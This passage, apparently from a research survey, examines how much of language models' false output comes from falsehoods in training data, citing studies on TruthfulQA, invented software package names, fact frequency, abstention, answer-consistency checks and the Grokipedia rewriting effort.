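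Current scores are hard to interpret because many true answers can be identified from their wording. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses six features of an answer's style, without using the question. It identifies true answers in the two-choice version with 68.9% accuracy. That is higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on a public leaderboard in September 2026, although the leaderboard measures answers to the questions themselves. On the older multiple-choice version, *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports 79.6% accuracy with the questions hidden.

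The leading models are still somewhat prone to misconceptions. According to *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), users' wrong suggestions influenced these models' answers in 3.1–11.8% of cases on TruthfulQA questions, but in only 0.6–5.9% on trivia.

TruthfulQA scores cannot show what share of a model's false statements are copied from its training data, because the researchers picked questions on which copying was likely. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions, 200 of which concern popular misconceptions. It gives a copied falsehood in answer to 80 of those 200, and invents wrong answers to 490 of the other 9,800. Copied falsehoods then make up 14% of its errors overall, but all of its errors on the misconception questions.

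### Invented software packages

In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) began by giving 14 models 10,923 prompts covering a wider range of tasks, nine in all. They split the responses into single claims and checked these automatically. GPT-4's error rate ranged from 4% for the names of software packages to 86% for a set of yes-or-no questions that asked for a justification.

They then searched pretraining corpora for the sources of some of the errors, which they sorted into three classes:

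- Type A: the corpus contains the correct fact.
- Type B: the corpus contains an incorrect fact, or one that the model has taken out of context.
- Type C: the corpus contains neither.

An error can belong to both Type A and Type B. For example, a corpus might contain both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and claims on conspiracy websites that he was born in Kenya. Type B includes imitative falsehoods and also errors that a model makes by misusing true text.

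The clearest evidence of copying came from software packages, collections of code that programmers install and reuse. The researchers asked models to write Python programs, listed the package names in them that were missing from Python's public index, and searched for those names in a corpus.

| Model | Corpus searched | Distinct invented names | Names found in the corpus | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
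| OLMo 7B | Dolma | 73 | 28 | 38% |
| Llama 2 7B | C4 | 53 | 23 | 43% |
| Llama 2 13B | C4 | 58 | 26 | 45% |
| Llama 2 70B | C4 | 61 | 31 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | C4 | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Llama 3 70B | C4 | 29 | 21 | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 38 | 16 | 42% |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 25 | 13 | 52% |

These counts are small. With 21 matches among 29 names, the 95% confidence interval for the match rate is roughly 54% to 85%. The differences between models are also hard to interpret, because only OLMo has a public training corpus, Dolma. For the others, the researchers searched public collections of web pages that may resemble the real training data. If a name appears in C4, it was on the web and Llama's developers could have collected it, but a name's absence from OpenWebText is only weak evidence that it was missing from GPT-4's training data, which were probably far larger.

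### Names that came from true text

A corpus can contain a matching name without containing a falsehood. Ravichander and colleagues read some of the matching documents for five names per model. They found that some names referred to a file in the programmer's own project or to a package that had since been withdrawn. Others were parts of a larger package or came from programs in another language.

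Other packages have one name in the index and another in code. Programmers install "djangorestframework" but import it as "rest_framework". The researchers counted "rest_framework" as an invention by Llama 2, although it is the correct name to import.

A filter that removed only false statements would keep all these documents. The researchers don't report how many of the matches came from documents like these, so 38% to 72% can't be read as the share of invented names that accurate data would prevent.

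The confusion over names affected the results of a newer study, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). It tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that 3.6–5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Earlier versions of the study reported higher rates. They counted 1,394 of Claude Haiku 4.5's mentions as nonexistent packages, but 189 of these were correct import names of real packages.

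All five models produced the same 104 nonexistent package names. Churilov suggests that the models may have been trained on the same tutorials, which call a package by an informal name, or that they extend naming conventions too far. In the second case, the names would be fabrications even though every model produced them. Churilov did not search a corpus to find out which explanation is right.

OLMo's results are better evidence of fabrication, because the researchers searched its own pretraining corpus and did not find 45 of the 73 package names it invented. A package name is easier to search for than a fact, which can be worded in many ways. The search could still have missed some names that were spelled differently, and OLMo could have learned others during fine-tuning, but fabrication probably explains most of the 45.

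### Impossible meetings, senators and summaries

Ravichander and colleagues also asked models to describe famous meetings between people whose lifetimes did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. OLMo complied with 66% of these requests, Llama 3 8B with 7% and GPT-4 with almost none. The researchers checked 100 false accounts from each of three models and found that the two names rarely appeared in the same document. Even a document with both names would probably not describe a meeting. It might, for example, list philosophers and inventors.

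The corpora therefore contained little support for these stories. The false premise came from the user's question, and the model made up the details. Correcting the training text would not remove the premise from the question, but GPT-4's results suggest that a model can learn to reject it.

In another task, the researchers asked models whether any US senator had represented a particular state and attended a particular college. The right answer was always no, so any senator a model named was wrong. For the Llama models, C4 commonly contained a Wikipedia article giving the named senator's real education. So most of these errors occurred even though the truth was available, because the model either had not retained it or had failed to use it.

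The search was less thorough for false statements about the senators. The researchers looked for documents that mentioned both the senator and the wrong college, and checked a sample of ten for the false claim. They could have missed a false claim elsewhere in the corpus.

When models summarise an article, most of their errors misrepresent the article itself. The researchers examined 100 unsupported statements from the models that summarised best. In 83 cases, the model had misread or distorted the article, for example by attributing an action to the wrong person. In the other 17, it had added a claim from outside the article, and OLMo made 11 of these errors. In another sample of 50 OLMo errors, 46% involved added claims. The researchers checked ten relevant training documents for each added claim they could trace, and found no source for any of these claims.

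These errors differ from those in the earlier experiments on cleaning summarisation data, where many of the training summaries were faulty. Ravichander and colleagues did not examine the models' fine-tuning examples, so some of the 83 distortions could come from fine-tuning. Correcting facts in the pretraining corpus would do little to prevent those.

### How often a corpus states a fact

Researchers can also compare a model's accuracy with how often its training text states the true answer. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did this for trivia questions by counting documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around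 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

When people answered another set of questions with the relevant text in front of them, they did best on the questions with the fewest related documents in the training data. This suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder.

The document counts are only rough. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The same problem affects any search that looks for two names in one document, including the search for impossible meetings.

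To test whether the documents caused the correct answers, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained it again after deleting all the documents they had counted for a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many of these documents, but little on questions that had few, which the first model already answered badly.

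The experiment shows that missing text causes wrong answers, but it does not test the effect of false text. Correcting false statements instead of deleting documents could measure the share of models' false assertions that accurate training data would prevent. Ravichander and colleagues leave such experiments to future work.

Frequency still matters in newer models. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the authors of 9,108 academic papers. They measured errors as

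error rate = (invented + omitted names) / (correct + invented + omitted names).

If a paper has three authors and the model names one of them plus two other people, the error rate is 80%, because four of the five names appear in only one of the two lists. For papers with at most two citations, the average error rate exceeded 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude.

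The researchers used citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appeared in the models' training data, which are secret. They checked this choice by searching the public training data of OLMo 2, where rarely cited papers hardly appeared. If the other models' training data are similar, they contained few wrong author lists to copy, so the models must have made up most of the false names. The models had no option to say "I don't know", so the error rates probably overstate how often a chatbot would volunteer false names.

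GPT-4o did much better when it could choose the right list of authors from four options. Even for papers with at most two citations, it scored 79% after a correction for guessing. Zhong and colleagues conclude that its main difficulty is retrieving facts, not a lack of knowledge. That may go too far, since a model that knows who works on a subject could choose correctly without having stored who wrote the paper. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when the wrong options included a real collaborator of the first author, though it stayed well above chance.

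A newly invented concept has no web pages about it, true or false, so the training text can't contain the right answer to a question about it. A model that describes such a concept must be making up the description. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models respond to invented concepts much as they do to rare real ones.

### True associations that produce false answers

A true and common fact can lead a model to a false answer. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OLMo 7B had to complete a sentence about a successful singer born in New York whose name began with "El". The model often chose Elton John, who is English, when Elvis Crespo would have fitted. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made Elton John a more likely answer, although this detail is no evidence for him. Elton John composed songs for the film, so his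 name and its title appear together in many accurate documents.

The researchers measure the link between a trigger in the prompt and words in the answer as

association = log [P(words in answer, given trigger in prompt) / P(words in answer)].

Suppose "Elton John" appears in 1% of all answers but in 20% of answers to prompts that mention *The Lion King*. The ratio is 20, and the association is its natural logarithm, about 3.0. The model gives a false answer when that answer's associations with the prompt outweigh those of the right one.

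To find the triggers, the researchers replaced parts of a prompt and recorded which remaining words kept producing the same error. They then searched Dolma, OLMo's training corpus, for documents containing the trigger and calculated how many also contained the wrong answer. The more often the two appeared together, the more reliably the trigger reproduced the error, with a correlation of 0.72. This supports the idea that the errors come from patterns in the corpus, but the researchers did not record whether each document made a false claim about how the two were connected, a true one, or none.

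The pattern also appears in a larger model, GPT-4o. When the researchers gave it the web address of a 2014 paper and asked for a summary, it described a different, much more famous paper on a training method called Adam. It still named Adam when they replaced most of the prompt with random words but kept part of the address.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* formalises such cases as shortcuts, in which a frequent pairing in the corpus outweighs the evidence in the prompt. *PretrainRL* (2026) attributes factual hallucination to an imbalance between common and rare facts rather than to polluted data. This explanation fits the Elton John example, but models may also copy misconceptions that many pages repeat. Correcting false statements would leave most of the imbalance in place, because the common facts that displace the rare ones are true.

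*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's answer and all of the model's training data, including post-training data. A user can open the matching documents to check a claim. But the system can miss the source of a falsehood if the model has reworded it, and a matching passage may come from a document that goes on to refute the claim.

Other methods estimate which training examples influenced an answer, whatever their wording. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) fine-tuned models on 900 sound examples and 100 with factual errors, and its method identified the faulty ones almost perfectly. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, also plants false facts among 5,473 training examples. These tests show that the methods can find known errors in a small dataset, but finding the unknown source of an ordinary falsehood among trillions of tokens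 is much harder.

### Repeated errors and scattered guesses

Asking a model the same question many times shows whether its wrong answers are consistent, and this requires no access to the training data. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, it might have learned that answer from its training text, but if its wrong answers vary, it is probably guessing.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, drew 30 answers to each of a set of trivia questions from four small open models, at a temperature of 1. They sorted the questions by the answers:

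| Pattern | Definition |
|---|---|
| Consistently correct | The right answer at least half of the time |
| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer at least half of the time |
| Two competing answers | The right answer and a wrong one about equally often, at least five times each |
| Many answers | More than ten different answers |

These patterns, together with a category for refusals, covered 96% of the errors made by one of the models, Mistral 7B Instruct. Random sampling also produces occasional errors in the "consistently correct" group.

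The researchers also trained small classifiers to predict the pattern from a model's internal activity while it answered. Consistent errors were harder to detect this way than questions with many answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.59 to 0.67 for consistent errors and 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with many answers.

In some cases the model had access to the right answer but seldom gave it. The researchers trained another classifier to judge whether an answer was correct, and used it to choose among the 30 answers. For Mistral 7B Instruct, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question. These included some on which the model had usually given the same wrong answer, so those errors can't all be due to missing facts.

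Different answers to the same question are good evidence that a model isn't copying a falsehood from its training data. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. Repeated answers are weaker evidence for copying, because a model can repeat a falsehood that isn't in its training data. GPT-4o repeatedly named the Adam paper without needing any false text about the paper in question, and a model that knows only someone's occupation may keep guessing the most common birthplace for people in that job. Varied answers don't rule out copying, since a copied falsehood can alternate with the truth, as it did in the experiments that mixed true and false statements.

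Orgad and colleagues did not search the models' training data, so they could not tell which of the repeated wrong answers had a source there. Researchers could find out by repeating the experiment with an OLMo model, searching its corpus for each repeated wrong answer, and reading the matching documents to see whether they state the falsehood.

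## How much falsehood data curation could remove

Some of a model's false answers come from false statements in its training text. Call these the inherited errors, and let i be their share of all the model's false answers. They include both copied falsehoods and errors built on them. Even after a curator fixes the text, the model may still answer some of the same questions falsely. If g is the fraction of inherited errors for which this happens, then

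share removed = i × (1 − g).

If a curator corrects every false statement, the formula gives the removable share. If the curator only deletes suspect text, g is usually higher. The formula doesn't include side effects on other questions, which can be serious if the curator deletes true statements by mistake.

### Correcting and deleting

Suppose that a model gives 1,000 false answers and inherited 200 of them. All the numbers in this table are hypothetical.

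| Source of the false answers | False answers now | Still false after correction | Still false after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misconception on many pages, with little true text | 100 | 10 | 60 |
| A mistake about a fact that many other pages get right | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| A mistake on the only page that gives the fact | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| No false statement in the text | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 845 | 900 |

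Correction removes 155 of the 1,000 false answers, so the removable share is 15.5%. Deletion removes 100, or 10%.

Most of the difference between correcting false pages and deleting them comes from misconceptions. A curator who corrects a misconception on a thousand pages gives the model a thousand true statements to learn from. If the curator deletes those pages instead, hardly any text on the subject remains, and the model often guesses. For a well-documented fact, both methods work because other pages already state it correctly. Neither helps much with a fact that appears on only one page, since models often fail to retain what they see only once in training.

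Deleting falsehoods from training data can prevent more errors than correcting them when a question lets the model avoid the subject. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, correcting the false posts cut the errors about arrests and charges from 32 to 21, while models trained only on neutral text made 3 such errors. A model asked for someone's birthday, however, can avoid the subject only by abstaining.

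### Estimates for different kinds of question

Studies that directly measured the effect of correcting training data used planted errors or single tasks such as summarising. None corrected a web-scale corpus and retrained a general model on it, so estimates for most questions have to rely on indirect evidence.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked four leading models each of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA twice. Each model then judged whether its own two answers agreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, only about a third of the wrong answers passed this check. A model that has firmly learned a falsehood from its training data should repeat it, so most inherited errors should be among those that passed. This suggests that these three models inherited at most about a third of their errors on SimpleQA.

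That upper bound is loose because repetition is an imperfect sign of copying. About two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers passed the repetition test. The model had declined to answer a third of the questions, which probably left fewer scattered guesses among its errors.

The ranges below are rough judgements, and they apply to correction, not deletion.

| Question or task | False answers that correction might remove | Basis |
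|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary facts that few pages give, such as obscure birthdays | 0–10% | Corpora say little about these facts, true or false |
| Counting, arithmetic and combining known facts | 0–10% | The model usually misuses correct information |
| Short factual questions such as SimpleQA | 5–30% | Most wrong answers change on a second attempt |
| Names of software packages | 10–35% | OLMo's corpus contained 38% of its invented names, some of them in true text |
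| Popular misconceptions | 35–80% | Correcting the bushfire posts removed 34% of all the errors counted and 80% of the false claims about arrests |
| Summaries and conversations, after training on badly flawed examples | 55–70% | Retraining on cleaned examples |

Only the last two ranges come from experiments with corrected data. The figure for misconceptions may be too high for a finished chatbot. The figure for summaries and conversations would be lower for a developer whose examples are already sound.

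### Truths that a filter deletes

A curator has to find false statements before removing them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 statements are false, and an automatic checker catches 90% of the false ones but also rejects 5% of the true ones. Deleting everything it rejects removes 18 false statements and 49 true ones. The remaining text is 99.8% accurate, up from 98%, but nearly three-quarters of the deleted statements were true.

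If other pages repeat the deleted truths, the model loses little. But suppose that each statement is the only source for its fact, that users ask one question about each, and that an idealised model retains everything it reads and guesses wrongly about everything else. Trained on the original text, the model would give 20 false answers. Trained on the filtered text, it would give 69, because it would repeat the 2 surviving falsehoods and guess wrongly about the 67 facts whose statements the checker deleted. If it abstained whenever it lacked the answer, it would give only 2.

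An average rejection rate can also hide heavy losses among obscure facts, which are harder for a checker to confirm and which a model is least likely to learn from elsewhere. Suppose that 900 of the true statements are well known and 80 are obscure. A checker that rejects 1% of the well-known statements and half of the obscure ones still deletes 49 true statements, but 40 of them are obscure.

Rewriting the rejected statements carries a different risk because it can introduce new falsehoods. If the checker corrected all 18 falsehoods but also turned the 49 rejected truths into false statements, the text would contain 51 false statements instead of 20.

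A 5% rejection rate may be optimistic. Ravichander and colleagues compared some of their automatic checkers with human judgements, using 100 samples per task. The checkers agreed with the humans on 91% of claims in summaries and 92% in simplified texts. In both tasks, the checker could compare each claim with the original text, but for claims in a web corpus there is often no such text.

### Disputed and changing facts

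Checking a claim also requires deciding which source to trust. Ravichander and colleagues chose one reference source for each task, and they acknowledge that sources can conflict and that a different choice could change which claims count as errors. A curator of a whole corpus has to make this choice for every subject it covers.

Some statements become false after a curator has checked them. "SpaceX is a privately held company" was true until the company sold shares to the public in June 2026. The curator can prevent this by adding a date, as in "SpaceX was privately held in May 2026". But a model trained on the dated sentence may still leave out the date when it answers, so the corpus also needs newer text.

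### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

In June 2025, Elon Musk complained of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data. Axios quotes his plan to have Grok rewrite all human knowledge, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and then to retrain on the result. Because the plan involved both adding information and removing errors, even a clear success would not have shown how much removing errors contributed.

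The plan began with a dispute about what was true. Gold, reporting for CNN, writes that Musk had called one of Grok's answers "objectively false" although it cited government sources, including the Department of Homeland Security. Within three days of that, he announced the rewrite and asked users of X, his social network, for "divisive facts" to help train the model. Curators who disagree about whether such sources are reliable would produce different corpora, and each could call their own error-free.

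That September, according to Fortune (2025), Musk explained the method at a conference. Grok would assess what was true, partly true, false or missing in a source such as a Wikipedia page, then rewrite it accordingly. Telecom Live's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* reports that he wanted to treat books, PDFs and websites the same way.

The most visible result was Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia that Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles written by Grok. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, found that Grok had often taken articles almost entirely from Wikipedia, and that Grokipedia tended to contain errors where it differed. *What did Elon change?* (2025) cites Taha Yasseri's review of 1,800 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and their Grokipedia counterparts. Yasseri also found Grokipedia highly derivative, and concluded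 that it emphasised fluent narrative over attribution. Weak attribution makes it harder for a later curator to check Grok's changes.

In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, PolitiFact founder Bill Adair (2026) compared the Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles about himself. He found no errors in Wikipedia's 700 words. Grokipedia's article borrows heavily from Wikipedia but runs to 5,600 words, and he found 32 errors in it, although it was labelled as fact-checked by Grok. A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002.

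Adair checked only articles about himself and his namesake, so his count is weak evidence of Grokipedia's overall error rate. But it shows that a rewriting model can add many errors to a text that had none. He also credits Grokipedia with finding details and context that Wikipedia often lacks, so the rewriting may have made the text more complete but less accurate.

Keeping Grokipedia up to date also proved difficult. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) found no sign that any article had changed between 24 April 2026 and their report in August. The article on SpaceX did not mention the June share sale, although several users had suggested adding it. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair.

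It is unclear whether xAI carried out the retraining. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* notes that xAI did not disclose the training data for Grok 4, the model that followed Musk's announcement, and there seems to be no public report of a later Grok model being trained on the rewritten text. Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.20 the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 17%, in a ranking from earlier in 2026. This is weak evidence for the plan, because a model can also lower its rate by abstaining more often.

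### Adding and repeating true facts

Curators can also reduce false answers by adding true text, but this reduction does not count towards the removable share because adding text does not correct any false text. Lin and colleagues raised accuracy from 7% to 66% with rewritten Wikipedia articles, which would cut wrong answers by 63% if the model answered every question.

A curator has to find out which facts are missing before adding them. PleIAs tested intermediate versions of its models while building SYNTH. *It's All Training* explains that PleIAs added the articles on law, medicine and chemistry to fill gaps these tests revealed. PleIAs also added 3,727 pages from Wikibooks, mostly on cooking and other practical subjects that encyclopaedias neglect.

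Concentrating on selected articles limits the breadth of a model's knowledge. The SYNTH models did much worse than similar web-trained models on some tests of broad knowledge, including one on geography, and PleIAs attributes this to its limited set of sources. Adding every obscure fact would not solve this, because varied text takes up a model's limited capacity even when it is true. Curators also cannot add facts that nobody has published, such as some people's birthdays.

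### Letting a model abstain

Other remedies leave the training data as they are. The effect of abstention is clear in two small OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA, once with the questions alone and once with instructions to make their best guess.

| Model | Instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
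| GPT-5-mini | Make a best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Make a best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When o4-mini and GPT-5-mini both guess, their results are almost the same, so o4-mini's far higher error rate on the plain questions has little to do with its factual knowledge. Compared with guessing, abstaining removed 73% of GPT-5-mini's wrong answers and about a quarter of its right ones.

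Telling models the penalty for errors can also help. Kalai and colleagues told the four larger models the scoring rule, which made the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the reward for a right one, so a model's score was its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. Grok 4's score rose from 2 to 22, GPT-5's from 5 to 18, Claude Opus 4.5's from 7 to 14 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 43 to 46. The models remained overconfident, though. When the penalty was three times the reward, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to answer nothing.

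### Checking whether two answers agree

The test of repeated answers also works as a remedy. A model gives its first answer if it judges its two answers consistent, and otherwise says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues report the percentage of questions answered correctly and a score that subtracts the percentage answered incorrectly. Without the check, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of questions correctly and scored 43, so it answered 28% incorrectly.

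| Model | Wrong, before | Wrong, after | Right, before | Right, after | Reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% | 33% |

When a check compared two answers to each question, Gemini 3 Pro gave 19 fewer wrong answers and 10 fewer right ones per 100 questions. GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones. The check takes more computation than answering once. It also lowers accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, which Kalai and colleagues think discourages developers from using it.

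The check works best on scattered guesses and worst on falsehoods that a model has learned firmly. Correcting the training text can remove those firmly learned falsehoods, so the two remedies complement each other. In the hypothetical example with 1,000 false answers, suppose that the check catches 80% of the 800 errors that have no false source but only 20% of the 200 inherited ones. It then removes 680 errors and leaves 320, of which 160 are inherited, so the inherited share rises from 20% to 50%. If correction works equally well on the remaining inherited errors, the share of errors that it could remove rises from 15.5% to about 39%.

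### Looking facts up

A search engine lets a model find facts that it never read or did not retain, which correcting its training text cannot do. Even a database built from the model's own training text helped in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, and web search covers far more. OpenAI says that some models now score nearly 100% on SimpleQA but does not say how. Search was probably involved, because Kalai and colleagues' four models scored between 37% and 71%, apparently from memory.

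Some questions still have no published answer, and a model can also misread the sources it finds. Adair's count gives some idea of how the errors change when a model uses sources. Grok drew on Wikipedia and other websites for the article about him, and only seven of the 32 errors he counted seemed to be pure inventions. The merged biography likewise contained real details about two people.

Search can also expose users to falsehoods from the web, and Grokipedia is already one of the sources. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with roughly 25 million citations of Wikipedia.

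### Results for current models

Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience benchmark scores models from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and abstentions leave it unchanged. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the leading models scored slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. In late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

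Better knowledge explains part of the improvement. The highest accuracy rose from 57% for GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026 to 68% for Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis suggested in 2025 that Grok 4, then the most accurate model, may have led because of its size and the amount of computation used to pretrain it. Rising accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that training data has become cleaner.

Abstention explains much of the difference between the current leaders. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Claude Fable 5.1 answers about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is not among the three highest that Artificial Analysis lists, the lowest of which is 66%, so its error rate is at most about 12%. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore answers fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1, but it gives at most slightly more than half as many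 false answers.
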